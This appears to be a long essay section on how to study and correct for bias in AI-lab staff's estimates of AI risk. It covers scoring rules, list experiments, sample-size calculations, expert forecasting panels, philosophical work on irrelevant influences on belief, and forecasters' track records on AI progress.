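Researchers can pay people for accurate forecasts of smaller events, such as whether any lab will report a model breaking out of its test environment by June, though not for being right about extinction. A common scoring rule deducts an amount proportional to the square of the error, so the prize might be $100 minus $100 times that square. Someone who believes the chance is 20% then expects to lose $16 by saying 20% and $17 by saying 10%. The honest answer always has the highest expected payment, but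 here the difference is only $1, so the payment won't do much to discourage people who badly want to say 10%.

If recruits' forecasts fall after they join, they have probably learned something if they also become more accurate than rejected finalists. Wishful thinking is more plausible if they become less accurate. The researchers would need many questions over several years, because one surprising incident could make the most pessimistic group look like better forecasters than they are. They should avoid questions about a forecaster's own employer, since staff may already know the answer or be able to influence it. Accuracy on minor incidents might also be a poor guide to the accuracy of estimates of a catastrophe.

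Every questionnaire should include a few risks unrelated to the employer, such as a severe pandemic or a nuclear war, to identify people who are optimistic in general. If people's estimates of these risks fell after they joined the company, along with their estimates of the risk from AI, a well-paid job might simply have made them more cheerful.

### Beliefs that people don't state

Employees may keep a high estimate to themselves, or exaggerate their worry at a company where everyone seems worried. A list experiment can estimate how many staff actually hold a belief without asking anyone to state it directly. Researchers randomly split staff into two halves and show one half four harmless statements, such as "I cycle to work". Each person reports only how many are true. The other half does the same with those four statements plus a sensitive one, such as "I think there is at least a 10%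 chance that AI will cause human extinction". If the first half averages 1.9 and the second 2.2, about 30% of staff hold the sensitive belief. An answer reveals whether someone holds it only if they are in the second half and report that none or all of the statements are true, so researchers choose harmless statements that make both answers rare.

A list experiment is less precise than a direct question, a trade-off between bias and variance that Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020) describe in *When to Worry About Sensitivity Bias*. With 236 employees and a typical spread in the counts of about one item, the estimate of 30% would have a margin of error of about 25 points either way. A direct question would have a margin of about 6 points, although people might not answer it truthfully. Blair and colleagues combined 30 years of list experiments and found that dishonesty on sensitive topics often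 shifted answers by less than 10 points. Detecting a 10-point shift with a list experiment would take more than 3,000 people, which is more than most labs could provide. The method could therefore detect widespread concealment at a lab, but not a modest amount. It also measures only a group's average, so it can't track changes in one person's hidden belief.

### How many people the study needs

Researchers should first decide how small an effect would still matter to them. *Sample Size Justification* (2023) describes this among other approaches. Suppose they want to detect a change of 0.2 standard deviations. Estimates of AI risk are skewed by a few very high figures, so it makes sense to measure them as the logarithm of the odds. If the standard deviation on that scale is 1.5, a fall of 0.2 standard deviations would take someone from 10% to about 7.6%.

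Asking the same person twice helps because much of the variation between people cancels out. If answers have a correlation of $r$ between the two surveys, the variance of the change is $2(1-r)$ times that of a single answer. With a correlation of 0.7, the number of entrants needed is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 2(1 - 0.7)}{0.2^2} \approx 118$$

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the job has no effect. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of the chosen size. But these 118 people would be enough only if nothing else changed in the meantime. To allow for changes that affect everyone, the study needs a comparison group, whose own random variation doubles the requirement to about 236 in each group. Other designs need more:

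| Design | Needed in each group |
|---|---|
| Entrants and a comparison group, questioned before and after | 236 |
| The same groups, questioned only afterwards | 393 |
| Before and after, for an effect of 0.125 standard deviations | 603 |
| Near-miss applicants, if passing the bar raises the chance of joining by 80 points | 368 |
| Near-miss applicants, if it raises the chance by 30 points | 2,617 |

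The effect of 0.125 is half the gap between debaters on opposite sides of a motion, which makes it a reasonable guess at how far a mild stake shifts one side. The last row uses the jump in participation at Teach for America's admission bar. That programme could work with such a weak comparison because it had more than 90,000 finalists to contact. A lab would have to give its hiring bar a larger effect on who joins, perhaps by drawing lots among candidates its interviewers could not rank.

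All these figures count only people who answer both times. If one in 20 machine-learning students later joined a frontier lab, the researchers would have to recruit about 4,700 students to get 236 entrants, even if nobody dropped out.

### The panels that already exist

The closest existing project is the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's first three monthly surveys. The 339 experts who completed at least one of them included computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in the AI industry. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of answers and can win prizes for accurate forecasts. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey.

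The panel has found little difference between people in different lines of work. Murphy and colleagues compared each pair of expert groups on questions about the pace and effects of AI, and found statistically significant differences in 32 of 408 comparisons, when about 20 would be expected by chance. This is some evidence that people at AI companies don't expect much faster progress than other experts do. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that the median AI-company employee and the median academic economist both expected American output to grow by 2.5% a year. But *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), based on interviews with 25 researchers, found that academics were more sceptical than frontier-lab researchers that AI could improve itself explosively.

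None of these comparisons measures how likely staff think a catastrophe is. The panel also has few frontier-lab staff. Of its 76 industry members, 20 worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. A comparison between those 20 and the other 319 experts could reliably detect only a gap of about 0.65 standard deviations or more. People at top labs made up 18% of those invited but 8% of those who answered the first survey. Weighting can correct for the low share of lab staff, but not for any difference between those who agree to take part and those who don't.

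The panel's main weakness for this purpose is that its industry members were already in the industry when it began. However, some of the other experts will change jobs. If 3% of the 263 people outside industry moved to a frontier lab each year, about 24 would do so in three years, having recorded forecasts before they joined. That is a fifth of the 118 needed, and the panel could study them at almost no extra cost by adding questions about risk, employer and shares.

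AIWI, a nonprofit that supports AI employees who raise concerns, is surveying staff at six labs with a questionnaire it designed with Coventry University. The questions are about barriers to speaking up rather than the size of the risk. To protect respondents, AIWI records no identifying information and doesn't require them to name their employer. It checks that they work at a lab partly by asking questions that only an insider would find trivial. This anonymity suits a single survey, but researchers running a panel need to know which answers came from the same person. Participants could each create a code from facts their employer doesn't know, such as a grandparent's month of birth, and enter it every time.

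### What stands in the way

A lab has little to gain by agreeing to such a study, because critics will hold either result against it. They will say that it corrupts its recruits' judgement if the recruits grow less worried, and ask what they have seen if they grow more worried. Labs sometimes consult their staff about safety, however. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR noted that the company's conclusion about automated research rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Without a lab's consent, researchers could still recruit students through universities and later ask how far they had got in any applications to labs. They would not have the interview scores, but people rejected in the final round would be a better comparison group than people who never applied.

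Staff also need to know that answering is safe. Even *Pacing the Frontier*, which senior executives signed, had many anonymous signatories. Kokotajlo's dispute with OpenAI over his shares shows why a former employee might refuse to answer. A participating company could confirm in writing that answering breaks no agreement, and the researchers could avoid secrets by asking for numbers rather than reasons. In a small team, a job title and a starting date can identify someone, so the researchers should publish results only for large groups.

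The small number of labs limits what the study could show, however many people took part. Colleagues influence one another, so their changes of mind are not independent. If 5% of the variation in those changes is shared by everyone at the same company, even thousands of recruits at five companies would provide no more information about labs in general than 100 unconnected people would. The researchers could still accurately describe those five companies, which currently account for much of frontier AI development.

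People's views on AI are also changing without a change of job. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the panel's answers to the same question nine months apart. On a ten-point scale of AI's expected impact on society by 2040, the average rose by 0.20 among experts, 0.39 among superforecasters and 0.07 among the public. If recruits' views drift like superforecasters' and the comparison group's drift like the public's, the researchers will mistake the difference for an effect of the work.

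Single events can be just as disruptive. IST surveyed national security leaders for *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, and its lead author said that loss-of-control incidents with frontier models after the survey closed would surely have influenced the results. The groups must therefore answer in the same week, and the study should take in new recruits over several years. When the next such incident happens, recruits who joined in different months will have worked for different lengths of time, which helps separate the effect of the news from the effect of the job.

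## How far to trust a builder's estimate

Until someone runs such a study, regulators and the public have to use builders' estimates without knowing whether anything lowered them, or what did. Each possible cause calls for a different correction, and the wrong correction can make an estimate less accurate.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

If selection is the whole explanation, asking builders to think harder won't help, because the people who saw more danger are working elsewhere. A regulator should also ask equally informed people who chose not to build, such as engineers who turned down an offer. In the earlier example with a true risk of 10%, only about one person in ten became a builder. A panel split equally between builders, who averaged 3.1%, and others, who averaged 10.8%, would over-represent builders, and its average would be only about 7%.

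If the cause is motivated reasoning, a regulator should prefer estimates from people who never had a stake, or who made them before they had one. Early estimates go out of date, but anyone can update them. Suppose an engineer put the chance that a model was dangerous at 10% before joining the company, and the model has since passed the evaluator's test described earlier, which lowers the figure to 3.6%. If the engineer now says 1%, they should be able to justify the rest of the fall with other evidence that is nearly four times as likely to appear if the model is safe as if it is dangerous.

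If builders have learned something on the job, discounting their estimates discards evidence. Ideally, they would publish that evidence or show it to assessors whom outsiders trust. If it has to stay secret, others may be able to use it only by relying on the builders' estimates.

A regulator who doesn't know why the job lowered builders' estimates can still partly correct for it. In the first worked example, the estimates fell from 6% to 4%. If the regulator thought learning and wishful thinking were equally likely to explain the whole fall, they could use 5% instead of 4%, and then correct for selection separately.

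### When the origin of a belief counts against it

Philosophers have debated whether learning why you hold a belief gives you a reason to doubt it. Their standard example comes from G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate study in 1961. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept the distinction between statements true by meaning alone and statements whose truth depends on the facts (the analytic/synthetic distinction), while those from Harvard tended to reject it. Both groups knew the same arguments. It disturbed Cohen that he seemed to accept the distinction because of where he had studied.

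Roger White argued in *You Just Believe That Because…* (2010) that Cohen should be troubled because equally able people have looked at the same arguments and reached the opposite conclusion. The story about universities, he argued, adds nothing to that. White also warned against requiring people to show their reliability without using the reasoning in question. Nobody could meet that standard for all their beliefs, so it would lead to doubt about almost everything.

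Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, disagrees with White about the source of the worry. In one of her examples, you read some data and become convinced that pet therapy helps elderly patients. The experimenters then tell you that they showed half the participants hidden images that made them misread the data, and that they can't say which half you were in. You shouldn't conclude that you were in the half that saw no hidden images because the data seemed compelling, since your reading of the data is what is in doubt. If people who saw no hidden images judge such data correctly 90% of the time, and people who saw them do so 50% of the time, your confidence should fall to about 70%, even if nobody disagrees with you.

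Vavova's rule is that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the belief or the arguments for it. The rule avoids general scepticism because it requires a positive reason for doubt, whereas the standard White criticised requires proof of reliability. Cohen could keep his view if, for example, he had reason to think that Harvard's professors were more charismatic and swayed their students more.

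Some evidence may allow more than one reasonable conclusion, and evidence about the risk from a new technology probably does. An engineer who puts the risk at 4% and an outsider who puts it at 9% might then both be rational. Vavova replies that people can still break their own standards. An engineer who accepts a reassuring test but would have rejected an alarming one of the same quality has reasoned badly by any standard.

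### A builder who learns of the research

Suppose an engineer who puts a risk at 4% reads that builders' estimates may be low because of selection or motivated reasoning. If the engineer already said 4% before applying, the job did not produce the belief, and White's analysis fits well. The engineer's reason to reconsider is that equally informed people who chose not to join put the risk higher.

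If the estimate fell to 4% after the engineer joined, the case is more like the pet therapy experiment. Studies that assigned stakes at random give a separate reason to suspect bias and show its likely direction, but they don't show how large it is in a long career. Correcting for a bias as strong as the debaters' would raise the estimate from 4% to only 4.6%, while correcting for one that had halved the odds would raise it to 7.7%.

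The engineer can't dispel the suspicion by citing the reassuring test results, because the job may have affected how the engineer reads them. But someone with no stake could read the same results with the company's name removed. If that reader also puts the risk at about 4%, learning better explains the fall in the engineer's estimate.

Most of the research concerns lawyers, debaters, smokers and business owners, so it may not give an individual engineer enough reason to change a specific estimate. Yarandi's *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors* describes "gray cases", in which learning where a belief came from is worrying but doesn't justify giving it up. The person still has a practical reason to investigate. An engineer could do so by listing the weaknesses in the safety case. The same exercise removed most of the bias among the business students in the motorcycle case.

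Builders who correct their estimates should say so and give the original figure. Otherwise, if the engineer has already raised 4% to 4.6%, a regulator may correct for the same bias again and raise it to 5.2%.

### Motives on every side

The main objection to discounting builders' estimates is that anyone's estimate can be explained away the same way. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) compares the AI industry with tobacco companies that assured the public cigarettes were safe. He argues that people whose careers, reputations and shares depend on AI will find it very hard to accept that it may be dangerous. But safety researchers have the opposite stake, and worry about AI probably drew many of them to the field. Forecasters are a selected group too, since some who came to think the risk was high may have left to work on reducing it.

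A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030*, an essay by the writer Benjamin Todd, also uses the tobacco comparison, but to argue that AI companies exaggerate. The commenter says that it is the job of AI company heads to overhype, and that we don't trust tobacco executives on the safety of tobacco either. The commenter would therefore discount builders' claims about how soon powerful AI will arrive, rather than the reassurances Yampolskiy would discount.

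Both could be right, because a company may gain by exaggerating how powerful its product is and how safe it is. The first exaggeration would raise an overall risk estimate and the second would lower it, so the estimate could look reasonable even if both exaggerations were large.

If critics could find a motive behind almost any estimate, biased or not, then finding one is very weak evidence of bias. They need evidence that estimates change with the stake, for example that builders' estimates fall after they take the job while those of people with the same information but no stake do not. Likewise, if safety researchers' estimates rose after they took the job by more than the evidence justified, that would suggest motivated reasoning in the other direction.

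The objection doesn't show that the biases are equal or that they cancel out. An engineer with a million dollars in shares has more money at stake than most people at nonprofits, although the experiment with buyers' and sellers' advisers suggests that money may matter less than loyalty. A wide disagreement also doesn't show which side is biased. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group, all experts in the subject, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Each group could attribute the other's estimate to its motives, but that wouldn't help anyone choose between the figures.

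A suspect motive doesn't refute an argument. If an engineer argues that two pumps can't fail together because they have separate power supplies, an inspector can check the wiring, whatever the engineer's motive. One common argument against working on AI safety now is that superintelligent AI is far off. Yampolskiy replies that developing safety mechanisms may take even longer, and the strength of that reply doesn't depend on who gives it.

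A builder's motive matters more when outsiders have to take the builder's word. They can inspect a plant's wiring, but they can't check a risk estimate of 4% given without its reasoning. They also can't see what the builder has left out. Someone who wants a plant to be safe may collect arguments that it is, all of them sound, and never look for arguments that it isn't. It is therefore more useful to have someone with the opposite stake look for missing arguments than to ask whether the builder is sincere.

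### Who has forecast AI accurately

Track records offer a way to judge forecasters without guessing at their motives. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated it the most. AI experts did better but also expected too little. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, though only slightly: what they predicted within six months typically took six to 18. These are some of the forecasts Todd checked:

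| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, in human working hours | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
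| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median AI researcher, December 2024) | September 2026 |

The people with the largest stake in rapid progress came closest to predicting it, which counts against dismissing company leaders' predictions as hype. They may have known more, since they see new models before anyone else. They may also always expect fast progress and have happened to make their forecasts in a fast period, like the Swedish entrepreneurs who looked accurate while the economy grew.

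The forecasts are also not very independent of each other. Todd writes that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether a recent acceleration would continue. It did, and anyone who had predicted this would have done well on most of these questions, so the record is closer to one successful prediction than to several. Forecasters did better over a shorter period. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* shows a median forecast of 40% for FrontierMath, against an actual 40.7%, but the median for Cybench, a test of hacking skill, was 20 percentage points too low.

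### Predicting capability and predicting harm

People who correctly predict how quickly AI improves may still be wrong about its effects on the world. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania accepts that people in the industry have been right about capabilities, but asks where the predicted growth, job losses and upheaval are. Todd likewise notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

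Capability forecasts are easier to improve than harm forecasts because new test scores appear every few weeks and often follow a trend. Harm also depends on safeguards, who misuses the technology and how governments respond, and an engineer may know little about these. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) notes in its review of earlier research that superforecasters in one field are not necessarily good in another, and that experts are often poor forecasters in their own.

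A clean record is very weak evidence that a forecast of a rare disaster was accurate. Suppose one person puts the chance of a catastrophe in the next ten years at 1% and another puts it at 10%. Someone who starts out thinking the two forecasts equally likely to be right should, after ten years without a catastrophe, give the first a 52% chance of being right and the second 48%.

In a 2022 forecasting tournament, short-term results did little to settle whose estimates of extinction risk to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the 169 participants included superforecasters and experts, and that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions with known answers by mid-2025. Those questions covered subjects such as AI benchmarks, renewable energy and nuclear weapons. Yet, as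 mentioned earlier, the AI experts' median estimate of the risk of extinction was about eight times the superforecasters'.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* favoured superforecasters over experts on biological catastrophes, based partly on what it calls "scant evidence" about their track records. Neither that evidence nor the superforecasters' later mistakes about AI progress shows which group is better at judging the chance of a disaster.

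A regulator could therefore trust builders about how soon very capable AI will arrive without trusting them about how dangerous it would be. In the earlier example, the engineer gave an 80% chance of such AI by 2050 and a 5% chance of a catastrophe if it exists, while the outsider gave 20% and 15%. Their overall estimates of the risk were similar, at 4% and 3%. Combining the engineer's estimate of progress with the outsider's estimate of danger gives 12%, and the opposite combination gives 1%.
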